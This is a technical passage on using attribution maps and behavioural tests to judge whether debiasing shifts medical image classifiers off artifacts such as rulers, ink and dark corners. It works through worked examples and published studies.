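Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give every fully black pixel a score of zero, so it can miss the dark corners in skin images even when they affect a classifier's output. In *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on images without dark corners and tested it on images that had them. It classified about 1% of 423 non-melanoma images with large dark corners correctly. Filling in the corners from the surrounding skin raised this to 43% or 50%, depending on the algorithm, but lowered melanoma detection from 99% to 81% or 72%.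 Pewton and colleagues point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black. The classifier had not learned the corners as a shortcut, since its training images had none, but its output clearly depended on them.

Margeloiu and colleagues rejected a black baseline for skin images because dark lesions would get almost no attribution. If a classifier shifted from relying on dark corners to relying on dark lesions, a map made with that baseline would show neither.

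Other baselines also miss some features. A white baseline misses white labels. A blurred copy of the image misses large uniform areas, which blurring barely changes, so it is hardly better than black for a big dark corner. Random noise matches some pixels by chance. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced *expected gradients*, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines from the dataset, so that no single pixel value has to be treated as unimportant. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If half of the baselines in the two-input example contain the artifact and none contain the lesion, the artifact gets the average of 4 and 0, which is 2. The more common an artifact is in the dataset, the more this averaging reduces its attribution.

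*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) instead draws baselines from the opposite class, for example tumour-free tissue when explaining a tumour slide. This should highlight artifacts that are rare in the opposite class, as shortcuts tend to be, better than artifacts common to both classes.

### Grad-CAM and Score-CAM

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, shows which cells of this grid support a class. If Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), Z the number of cells and y the class score, each feature map gets a weight equal to its average gradient:

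αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The map is then

Mᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

Clipping by the ReLU removes everything that counts against the class.

Score-CAM finds the weights without gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the classifier on the result. The weight is the rise in the class score over a blank image x₀:

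αₖ = y(x ∘ Hₖ) − y(x₀)

where Hₖ is the enlarged feature map and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. The weighted sum and the clipping are the same as in Grad-CAM. Dark corners are a problem here as well, because a black pixel stays black whatever number multiplies it. Every masked image still contains the corner.

Both methods produce coarse maps. Margeloiu and colleagues used ResNet-18, whose last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The markings on a ruler may be only two or three pixels wide. If the ruler lies next to the mole, its markings and the edge of the mole can fall in the same cell. The software then enlarges the grid to full size with smoothing, which spreads each cell's value into its neighbours. A bright patch over the edge of the mole could therefore come from the mole or the ruler. A cell in a deep network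 also usually draws on pixels far outside its own square, so even a cell over the mole may contain information from the ruler.

*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) shows Grad-CAM maps of skin lesions that break into separate blobs and spill onto hair and healthy skin. The paper's alternative method searches for the smallest mask that preserves the classifier's prediction, and the resulting masks follow the lesion closely. This is weak evidence that the classifier uses only the lesion, because the search favors smooth, compact masks, and lesions happen to have that shape. The search also favors small masks, so if the lesion alone is enough for the diagnosis, the mask can leave out a ruler that also raised the classifier's score.

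### Why the class activation map only rearranges the score

Many networks, including ResNets, end in a very simple way. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its mean, and a linear layer, or head, adds up the means with weights wₖ and a constant b:

y = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The gradient of y is then wₖ/Z in every cell of feature map k, so αₖ = wₖ/Z. Before clipping, the value of a cell is Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ/Z. Adding up all the cells and swapping the order of the sums gives

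Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ/Z = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = y − b

The unclipped map therefore breaks the class score down by cell. It adds only location, which the classifier does not use at this stage, since shuffling the cells would leave every mean unchanged.

This is reassuring in one way, because such a map does divide up the output. But clipping sets the negative cells to zero, so the remaining cells no longer add up to the score. Suppose the cells over the lesion add up to 4, those over the ruler to 2 and the rest, all negative, to −3, with b = 0. The score is 3, and the ruler's 2 is two-thirds of it. After clipping, the total is 6 and the ruler's share is only one-third. If retraining then brought the negative cells up to zero, the score would double to 6, but the clipped map would not change.

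### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion replaces a patch P of the image with a filler, such as grey, and records the drop in the output:

ΔP = f(x) − f(x with P replaced)

Margeloiu and colleagues slid a 50-by-50-pixel patch across the image in steps of 25 pixels and averaged the drops in the classifier's score where patches overlapped. Of the three methods, perturbation comes closest to measuring how much the classifier relies on a region, but the patches rarely match the outline of an artifact. Hiding one region at a time also misses redundancy. If either a ruler or an ink mark is enough for a high score, hiding only one leaves the score unchanged, so both get zero attribution.

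LIME hides many random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to the outputs. If zᵢ is 1 when part i is visible and 0 when it is hidden, LIME looks for the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢzᵢ)²

where π(z) gives more weight to versions closer to the original image. Each part's coefficient is its attribution. For images, the parts are usually patches of similar colour, so a thin ruler may end up in the same part as the skin around it.

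SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the n parts one by one, in every possible order, and averages the change that each part makes on arrival:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_orders [f(earlier parts and i) − f(earlier parts)]

The number of orders is astronomical for real images, so software takes a sample or works with a few large regions.

In the two-input network, the output is 0 with both parts hidden, 2 with only the lesion visible, 4 with only the artifact visible and 5 with both visible. The artifact adds 4 if it is revealed first and 3 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The lesion adds 2 if revealed first and 1 if revealed second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. LIME gives the same coefficients if all four versions of the input have equal weight. With more weight on versions near the original, its coefficients move towards the occlusion results.

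| Method on the two-input network | Lesion | Artifact | Artifact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients, artifact in baseline | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Integrated gradients, lesion in baseline | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| Occlusion with zeros | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| SHAP, or LIME with equal weights | 1.5 | 3.5 | 70% |

Perturbation methods need a filler for the regions they hide, just as integrated gradients need a baseline. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that a solid patch on a tissue slide resembles nothing in real tissue and distorts the scores. On a skin image, a black patch could itself act as an artifact. Hiding healthy skin behind black squares might well raise the melanoma score from the classifier that treated dark corners as a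 sign of melanoma.

### The model-randomization test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test of whether a map depends on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on that learning. They also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from normally trained networks.

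Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by a Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed. Both methods produced maps resembling the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model. Such maps could highlight a ruler in an image regardless of which network was being tested.

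Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the researchers kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The signs therefore carried most of the information about the model, and a researcher who takes absolute values before calculating an artifact's share loses that information.

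Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using this randomization test to rank methods because it can favour the wrong one. They found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradients on the test, but clearly better when they hid the highest-scoring regions and measured the drop in the model's output. Binder and several of his co-authors helped develop LRP.

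Random noise scores very well on the randomization test because the test measures how similar the maps are before and after randomization, and two unrelated patterns of random dots are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient maps pass.

Randomizing a network's top layers leaves much of its computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of skin, no set of weights above them can make it affect the output. Strong signals also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues prove that, for a single unit with random weights, if the activations in one region are at least ten times those in another region of the same size, the weaker region has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. In ResNets, some connections also bypass the randomized layer. When the researchers randomized one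 layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too.

The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomized.

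Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check, which seems right. If a method fails on the classifier in question, that is a good reason not to trust its maps of that classifier. Passing is only weak evidence that the maps would show the effect of debiasing, because a debiased network differs from the vanilla model far less than a trained network differs from a random one.

### How far maps of one medical model agree

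In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) changed only the baseline, using the same classifier and method throughout. They measured how well each map matched an expert's outline of the disease, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect match. On brain MRI scans, integrated gradients scored 0.21 with a blurred, white or random baseline and 0.39 with a black one. The best result, 0.46, came from averaging over artificial healthy versions of the same scan. The share of attribution outside the outline ranged from 60% to 84%.

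Changing the method had an even larger effect. IG2, a relative of integrated gradients that also adapts the path, scored 0.07 on the same scans. Geiger and colleagues compared the maps only with outlines, not with one another, but maps that score so differently against the same outlines cannot agree closely. On chest X-rays, every version they tried put at least 85% of the attribution outside the marked disease. The classifier may have used other parts of the X-ray, or the maps may just have been noisy.

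A perfect healthy baseline differs from the scan only where the disease is, so integrated gradients must assign all the attribution there, whatever else the classifier uses. This makes the good scores of healthy baselines less impressive. If the healthy version of a skin image kept its ruler, the ruler would get zero attribution, as in the two-input network. Geiger and colleagues, however, require the classifier's output on the baseline to be close to neutral, and a classifier that relies on the ruler should fail that condition. Researchers who use such baselines to look for artifacts should therefore report the classifier's output on the baseline.

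### When a map counts as evidence about a model

A map must respond to the trained weights in the form the researcher reports. If a method passes this test only when its values keep their signs, researchers should not use it to report shares of absolute values. The baseline or filler must differ visibly from the artifact, and the map must be fine enough to separate the artifact from the lesion. Researchers can easily check these conditions before they look at a debiased model.

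Comparing the maps of two models also requires a control for random variation in training. Margeloiu and colleagues trained the same skin classifier several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training images. The gradient and integrated-gradient maps differed noticeably between runs. A change in the maps after debiasing therefore means little unless it is larger than the change from retraining the vanilla model with another seed.

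An attribution map is a prediction about the classifier's behaviour, and it has to be tested. Innani and colleagues use "causal validity" to mean that changing a highlighted region changes the output. For a debiased classifier, it is just as important to test regions that are no longer highlighted, because changing them should leave the output the same.

One of Pewton and colleagues' classifiers had Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the lesion area, even though dark corners strongly affected its predictions. They trained it on images with artificial black corners pasted in so that it would learn to ignore them. On real images with large dark corners, its maps were brighter inside the lit circle, where the lesion is, than those of any other model they measured. Yet it classified only 13% of the non-melanoma images correctly, compared with 56% to 62% after they filled in the corners.

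## Measuring the shift from artifact to lesion, and testing reliance directly

A map can be bright over the lesion while an artifact still causes many of the classifier's mistakes, so researchers have to measure the maps and the classifier's behaviour separately. Map-based measures add up the relevance inside an outlined region. Direct tests add or remove the artifact, or change how often it accompanies each diagnosis, and record how the classifier's predictions change.

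### How much of a map falls on a region

Suppose a mask marks n of the N pixels in an image, so that it covers a fraction a = n/N of the area. If Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p, the region's share of the relevance is

S = Σ_mask Rₚ / Σ_image Rₚ

If the mask covers the artifact, S is the artifact relevance, which Pahde and colleagues compute from LRP maps. If it covers the lesion, S is the share of relevance in the lesion. A map unrelated to the masked region gives S = a on average, where a is the fraction of the image the region covers, so a share of 15% is no better than chance if the lesion covers 15% of the image.

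The artifact's and the lesion's shares of relevance need not add up to 100%, because most skin images also show healthy skin. If the artifact's share falls from 30% to 10% while the lesion's share stays at 40%, the relevance has moved to the surrounding skin. Anyone who claims a shift from artifact to lesion should report both shares.

Enrichment, E = S/a, is a region's share of relevance divided by its share of the image area, and it equals 1 by chance. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) uses this ratio for endoscopy images, where Grad-CAM maps put about 3.6 times as much relevance on polyps as expected by chance. Enrichment cannot exceed 1/a, so the maximum is 2 for a lesion that fills half the image and 50 for a ruler that covers 2% of it. The ratio is therefore suitable for comparing the same region before and after debiasing, but not for comparing a lesion with a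 ruler.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) uses a similar measure, the average positive relevance per pixel outside a box divided by the average inside it. This ratio is also 1 by chance, but low values mean the relevance is concentrated inside the box. If the box covers a tenth of the image and holds 40% of the relevance, the enrichment is 4 and the outside-inside ratio is 1/6.

A few extreme pixels can dominate any measure that adds up relevance. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports that this made plain gradient maps score best on a ResNet-50. Its alternative takes the n highest-scoring pixels in the image, where n is the number of pixels in the region, and calculates the fraction that lie inside the region. The score expected by chance is again a. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses both measures on computer-generated scenes, under the names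 relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy. Integrated gradients had a rank accuracy of 0.53 on those scenes and 0.65 for targets of more than 1,000 pixels, so this measure also gives higher scores for large regions.

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. An image counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the mask, and the score is the fraction of images with a hit. A random pixel would hit with probability a, but a rule that always points at the centre of the image is often a better baseline. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the test, reported that this rule hit the target in 69.5% of cases on one standard photo dataset and 27.7% on another. Skin lesions are also usually centred, so a map's score on skin images means little unless it beats the centre rule.

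Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between the map and the mask. The researcher keeps the brightest fraction t of the map's pixels and divides the area they share with the mask by the total area the two cover. If t = 20% and the mask covers a = 15% of the image, the IoU expected by chance is about 0.09. The highest possible IoU is 0.75, because the bright area is larger than the mask.

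IoU also drops when a map leaves part of the region dark. This makes sense for outlining a tumour but not for measuring reliance, since a network may need only part of an artifact to detect it. Pahde and colleagues inserted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, into skin images and mapped where their networks detected it. The IoU was consistently low because the networks responded mainly to the circle's border.

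| Measure | What it computes | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact relevance, or share in the lesion | Relevance in the region divided by total relevance | a |
| Rank accuracy | Fraction of the n highest pixels that lie in the region | a |
| Pointing game | Fraction of images whose highest pixel lies in the region | a, or the score of the centre rule |
| IoU | Shared area divided by combined area | about ta/(t + a − ta) |
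| Enrichment | Share of relevance divided by share of area | 1 |

The choice of mask matters as much as the formula. A thin ruler placed diagonally across a photograph may cover 3% of it while the ruler's bounding box covers half, and most of the relevance in that box could belong to the mole. *Analyzing Classifiers* gives the same warning about aeroplanes photographed during take-off. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) separately scores relevance on the object itself, because boxes often include background.

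### Four before-and-after measures

*Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, 2025) proposes four measures for comparing a debiased model with the vanilla one. The study uses photographs of faces rather than medical images. The task is to recognise a smile, and the unwanted cue is a necktie, which the researchers treat as a stand-in for the person's sex. Their aim is fairness, but a necktie that correlates with smiling poses the same technical problem as a ruler that correlates with melanoma.

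The measures use a rectangle of n pixels around the place where the necktie would be. Writing Rᵛ for relevance in the vanilla model and Rᵈ for relevance in the debiased one, they are:

- Rectangle Relevance Fraction (RRF) = Σ_rectangle Rₚ / Σ_image Rₚ, which is the share S again.
- Average Difference in Region (ADR) = (1/n) Σ_rectangle (Rₚᵛ − Rₚᵈ), which is positive if the average relevance fell.
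- Decreased Intensity Fraction (DIF) = the fraction of pixels in the rectangle with Rₚᵈ < Rₚᵛ.
- Rectangle Difference Distribution Testing (RDDT), which takes the drop in mean relevance inside the rectangle for every image and applies a one-sided t-test. RDDT is 1 if the average drop is above zero with p < 0.01, and 0 otherwise.

If two maps differ only by random noise, ADR should be about 0, DIF should be about one half, and RDDT should be 1 in only 1% of cases. The 1% figure is misleading because the test treats the images as a random sample but the two networks as fixed, so with enough images it can also detect differences that come only from the random seed. An RDDT of 1 therefore does not show that debiasing moved the maps.

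Sztukiewicz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for one pass through the data. They dropped some of the training images to set the correlation between neckties and smiling to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. They then applied each debiasing method to a separate set of images with the same correlation and tested on images in which neckties and smiling were uncorrelated. They repeated the experiment with hats instead of neckties, and with integrated gradients instead of LRP, and drew the same conclusions.

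They also measured behaviour, using equalized odds:

EO = max(|TPR₁ − TPR₀|, |FPR₁ − FPR₀|)

TPR is the share of smiling people whom the classifier labels as smiling, and FPR is the share of unsmiling people it labels as smiling. The subscripts stand for images with a necktie (1) and without one (0). A value of 0 means the error rates are the same in both groups. The gap widened for every method as the correlation grew, but most methods kept it below the vanilla model's.

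One of the methods changes only the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier answers "smiling". This left the maps unchanged, because they explain the score and the threshold is not part of the network. A classifier's decisions can therefore change while its maps stay the same.

Methods that changed the network also changed its attribution maps. In the averaged maps, two forms of adversarial fine-tuning modestly reduced relevance in the rectangle. Two methods that edit or penalise the network's internal representation of the necktie reduced this relevance more, although they are not designed to equalise error rates.

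The results of Sztukiewicz and colleagues support a looser connection between moving relevance off the cue and improving fairness than the "bidirectional relationship" they infer. An adversarial method had the best equalized odds, but the methods that edit representations produced the largest shifts in the averaged maps, so ranking the methods by the size of the shift would not rank them by fairness. The two representation-editing methods also lowered accuracy on the balanced test images. Neckties did not help to recognise smiles in those images, so a network that had simply exchanged the necktie for facial features should have become more accurate.

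Their charts include a model labelled "FINETUNE", which apparently received further training without debiasing. This is the right control for measuring how much of the shift came from debiasing, but they do not discuss its results in the text.

### Adding, removing and reversing the artifact

The most direct way to measure reliance is to add the artifact to an image x and see how much the score f changes:

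effect of adding = f(x with artifact) − f(x)

Researchers often report accuracy instead. Pahde and colleagues compare accuracy on clean test images with accuracy on a poisoned test set, in which they insert the artifact into images from every class. A large gap means the artifact changes many diagnoses. A small gap is less informative, because the artifact doesn't lower accuracy when it pushes an image towards the right answer. If 80% of the test images are benign, a classifier that answers "benign" whenever there is a band-aid will still be right on 80% of the poisoned images.

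Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoid this problem with a spurious score. They start with images that lack the artifact and that the classifier does not assign to class j, the class that the artifact accompanies in training. The spurious score is the fraction of these images that switch to class j when the artifact is added:

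spurious score = P(prediction with artifact = j | prediction without artifact ≠ j)

They call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 and "normal" if it is below 0.1 for every class and artifact they tested. Many debiased classifiers could fall between these limits, so the score is more useful than the label. Pasting anything into an image may also change a few predictions, and testing with a plain patch the same size as the artifact would show how many.

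*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* inserts five types of black frame or ruler marks into each test image of a skin lesion and similarly counts how many predictions switch. After debiasing, the rulers switched fewer predictions in all three network architectures.

Removing the artifact has the advantage that the test begins with a real one:

effect of removing = f(x) − f(x without artifact)

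Asare and colleagues tested reliance on a green inset that shows the position of the endoscope. The inset appears in 96.6% of their images of the normal cecum (the first part of the large intestine) and in none from the upper digestive tract, so a classifier could easily use it as a shortcut. They blacked it out and used McNemar's test to compare each classifier's answers on the same images before and after. This test uses only the images on which the classifier changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the inset does not matter, the two kinds of change should be about equally common.

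Removal has the same filler problem as perturbation maps. Winkler and colleagues avoided it with paired photographs, but this is rarely possible with existing images.

Developers can also keep the artifact and remove the lesion. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, trained classifiers on clinical skin photographs. In the original collection, ink appeared in 48% to 76% of images, depending on the diagnosis. They debiased a second classifier by selecting training images so that ink appeared in 66% of the images for every diagnosis. Then they replaced everything except the ink with the picture's average colour. The first classifier kept its diagnosis for 52% of the images. The second switched to "Other", the class for rare diagnoses, for 79%, so it kept its diagnosis for at most 21%.

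Their maps showed the same change much less clearly. The variance in ink relevance between diagnoses fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). Pfau and colleagues note that some bias might have remained without showing up in the maps.

A third kind of test reverses the artifact's correlation with the diagnosis without editing any images, as in the trap sets of Bissoto, Valle and Avila. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) makes the strength of this reversal adjustable. As the reversal grows stronger, a classifier that relies on the artifact should get steadily worse, while the performance of one that ignores it should not change.

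Reversal needs no pasted rulers or fillers, but it compares different patients. If photographs with rulers come mostly from one clinic, reversing the link between rulers and diagnosis also reverses the link between clinic and diagnosis, and either could cause a drop in accuracy. Reversal also gives one number for the whole test set, whereas adding or removing the artifact shows which images it affects.

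### Both kinds of measure on the example network

In the two-input network, h₁ = ReLU(2L + A) responds mainly to the lesion and h₂ = ReLU(3A − L) mainly to the artifact. Suppose debiasing changes only the last layer, either by weakening h₂ or by strengthening h₁. The relevances below follow the basic LRP rule, with both inputs equal to 1.

| Output | Lesion relevance | Artifact relevance | Artifact share | Effect of removing the artifact | Effect as a fraction of the output |
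|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ (vanilla) | 1 | 4 | 80% | 3 | 60% |
| h₁ + 0.25·h₂ | 1.75 | 1.75 | 50% | 1.5 | 43% |
| 3·h₁ + h₂ | 5 | 6 | 55% | 5 | 45% |

Weakening h₂ improves every measure. The artifact share falls from 80% to 50%, and the effect of removing the artifact falls from 3 to 1.5.

Strengthening h₁ lowers the artifact share almost as far, to 55%, but removing the artifact now changes the output by 5 instead of 3. The map-based measures also conflict. RRF falls, which suggests success, but ADR is 4 − 6 = −2 and DIF is 0, which suggest failure. The artifact contributes more than before, and its share has fallen only because the lesion's contribution grew faster.

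Whether this network has improved depends on how people use its output. If the output is the log-odds of melanoma, a doctor who reads the probability is worse off with the new model, because adding the artifact multiplies the odds by about 148 (e⁵), compared with about 20 (e³) in the vanilla model.

If the clinic only wants a yes or no, it can adjust the threshold to the new scale. Take benign images without the artifact, with L spread evenly between 0 and 2, and give each network the lowest threshold at which it calls none of them melanoma. The thresholds are 4 for the vanilla model, 4 for h₁ + 0.25·h₂ and 12 for 3·h₁ + h₂. Now add the artifact:

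- The vanilla score becomes L + 4, which is above 4 for every L greater than 0, so the spurious score is 100%.
- With h₂ weakened, the score becomes 1.75L + 1.75, which is above 4 when L exceeds 1.29. The spurious score is 36%.
- With h₁ strengthened, the score becomes 5L + 6, which is above 12 when L exceeds 1.2. The spurious score is 40%.

By this test, strengthening h₁ helped almost as much as weakening h₂. But if the clinic had kept the old threshold of 4, every image that the strengthened network classified as benign would have switched to melanoma when the artifact was added. The artifact share is 55% at either threshold, because the map does not depend on the threshold.

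The effect also depends on the image. Adding the artifact raises the vanilla network's output by 3 when the lesion is present and by 4 when it is absent (L = 0). An artifact that has little effect on obvious melanomas may have a considerable effect on harmless moles, where it would cause false alarms, so it is worth testing each diagnosis separately.

### Traps in comparing maps

**Scaling each panel separately.** Plotting software usually gives the highest value in each map the brightest colour. In the example, the artifact would have full brightness in all three maps, although its relevance is 4, 1.75 and 6. A common colour scale fixes this, but it also shows differences in the overall size of the output. If a debiased network were identical to the vanilla one except that its output was half as large, every positive score in the artifact would fall and DIF would be 100%, even though the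 two networks would rank all patients the same way.

Two classifiers with similar outputs can still produce maps on different scales. Pfau and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between two of their classifiers, but the distributions of relevance per image differed clearly. They recommend normalising the values for each model. Publishing both the share and the unscaled total would let readers recognise a case like 3·h₁ + h₂.

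Ignoring negative relevance prevents it from cancelling out positive relevance. If a ruler's markings have a relevance of 3 and its edges −3, counting both makes the ruler's share of the total zero, even though the network responds strongly to it.

Negative relevance can also make a success look like a failure. Sztukiewicz and colleagues found strongly negative relevance in the necktie area in images of smiling people wearing neckties, so the vanilla model treated neckties as evidence against a smile. If debiasing raised that relevance from −2 to 0, the signed formulas would give a negative ADR and a DIF of 0. Absolute values would correct this but would hide the direction of the effect. It is better to report the positive and negative sums separately, each as a fraction of the total absolute relevance.

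**Choosing examples by hand.** Maps vary so much between images that, even if debiasing had no effect on average, a test set of 1,000 images would probably contain a few in which the bright spot happened to move from the ruler to the mole. A figure showing only those images would wrongly suggest that debiasing had worked. Pfau and colleagues instead average the relevance on ink over the whole validation set. They also count how many of the highest-scoring pixels lie on ink, which does not depend on the scale of the map. The two summaries looked similar for Grad-CAM but not for a variant of gradient times input, so a study should choose its summary before looking at the results.

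The maps for the vanilla and debiased models should explain the same class on the same image. Software often explains whichever class the model predicts, so if the vanilla model classifies an image as melanoma and the debiased model classifies it as benign, the two maps explain different scores. The highlighting on a ruler could disappear for that reason alone. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected artifact and explaining the class that the artifact accompanies in training.

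*Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) shows how several of these traps can combine. Solomon et al. edited chest X-rays to remove signs of the patient's sex and age, and used a separate network to check whether the sex was still recognisable. For one X-ray, they show that network's Grad-CAM maps for "male" as the editing gets stronger, and note in the caption that each panel has its own scale. A bright spot over the lower lung fades as the probability of "male" falls towards 0.5, and they interpret this as the evidence of sex weakening.

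According to the caption, however, that probability was about 0.01 at the stronger settings, so the network was almost certain that the patient was female. The evidence for "male" had disappeared, but the edited image still indicated a sex, and a map for "female" might have shown where. The network was also the same in every panel and only the image changed, so the fading spot is evidence about the editing, not about a debiased classifier.

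## What maps show when debiasing does not use them

A map is better evidence about a debiased classifier if the debiasing method did not use maps. When a training method penalises relevance on rulers, a fall in ruler relevance shows only that the training worked as designed. When a method instead changes the images, or the weight each image gets in training, it does not directly target the maps, so a shift towards the lesion is separate evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how many maps the researchers looked at, how they chose them, and whether they also tested the classifier's behaviour.

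### Biases in tumour slides

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to networks that detect cancer in small images of stained tissue. In one dataset of 2,116 breast tissue images, the label described only the cell at the centre, so a network could learn to ignore the rest of the image. The researchers trained one network on the original images and another on random crops, in which the labelled cell was not always at the centre.

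They then averaged the absolute relevance over every test image and compared how much of it fell near the centre. The first network had most of its relevance near the centre, while the second had a more even spread. Since the average covers the whole test set, hand-picked examples cannot explain the difference.

The evidence that the correction changed the network's behaviour is weaker. The first network sometimes missed cancer cells away from the centre, and the researchers report that the correction improved the AUC by 5%. But elsewhere in the paper, AUC measures how well relevance identifies individual cancer cells, not how well the network classifies images, so the 5% improvement may also be in the maps.

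In a second experiment, the researchers pasted a 5 by 5 pixel square, about 0.06% of the image, into the top left corner of every cancer image. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same square, and its LRP maps highlighted that corner, even when averaged over all the images of a class. This is a useful check on LRP because the researchers knew which shortcut was available.

The third bias was a gap in the training data. One network was trained without examples of necrosis (dead tissue), and on five test images its maps marked about half of the necrotic areas as evidence for cancer. The average relevance of these areas varied much less in a network trained with such examples.

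The researchers argue that a single map can reveal a bias. But one map with a dark corner cannot show that a corrected network ignores the corner in all other images.

### Adversarial unlearning of ink and rulers

In adversarial unlearning, the network has one output, or head, for the diagnosis and another for detecting the artifact, with errors L_diag and L_art. The artifact head adjusts its own weights to lower L_art, while the shared layers adjust theirs to lower

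L_diag − λ·L_art

where λ sets the strength of the unlearning. The usual implementation is gradient reversal: the software flips the sign of the artifact head's gradient before passing it to the shared layers, so a step that would have made the ruler easier to detect makes it harder. An alternative, the confusion loss, trains the shared layers until the artifact head gives "ruler" and "no ruler" equal probabilities.

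Bissoto, Valle and Avila used seven artifact heads at once, which helped little on their trap test. Replacing everything outside the lesion with an average background helped more, raising the AUC of the same small network from 0.447 to 0.624. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) suggest that the heads may have interfered with one another, and they tested ink and rulers separately.

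They started from 35,574 ISIC images and exaggerated the ink shortcut by removing inked benign lesions and duplicating inked malignant ones. They made a second training set for rulers in the same way. For testing, they used the 130 lesions from Winkler and colleagues' study, with and without ink, and pasted rulers onto the clean versions. The table gives the average AUC over six training runs.

| Training | Clean | With ink | Clean | With ruler |
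|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Confusion loss | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Ink lowered the AUC by 0.088 without unlearning and by 0.034 with gradient reversal, so unlearning removed about three fifths of the drop. For rulers, the best method removed about three quarters of the drop. These are solid results, although the researchers had created much of the bias.

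In an appendix, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei compare plain gradient maps for the ordinary network on a clean lesion, the ordinary network on the same lesion with ink, and the gradient-reversal network on the inked lesion. This is a good design because the lesion stays the same. Judging by eye, they report that fewer pixels in the lesion stood out when there was ink, and that the highlighting returned to the lesion after unlearning. They take this as a sign that the network had learned not to use the ink.

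The paper does not give the number of maps inspected or a rule for choosing them, and it warns that plain gradients can miss features whose effect has levelled off. Its conclusion that the debiased network stopped using ink is also too strong, because ink still lowered that network's AUC.

Unlearning ink did not reliably improve performance on other images either. When they applied gradient reversal against ink to a larger network, trained on the original images, its AUC fell on four of five other test sets, in one case from 0.853 to 0.731. The confusion loss raised AUC on three of the five and lowered it on one.

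A debiased network can also be checked without maps, by analysing its representations directly. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared adversarial learning with methods that store the diagnosis and the unwanted cue in separate parts of the representation. They analysed the representations and found differences that classification scores had not revealed. The best models combined this separation with rebalanced training data. Analysing representations tests unlearning more directly than a map does, although a network can represent an artifact without using it.

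### Painting coloured patches out of the images

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used no attribution maps in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*. Their study is useful here because their two tests of shortcut reliance gave very different results.

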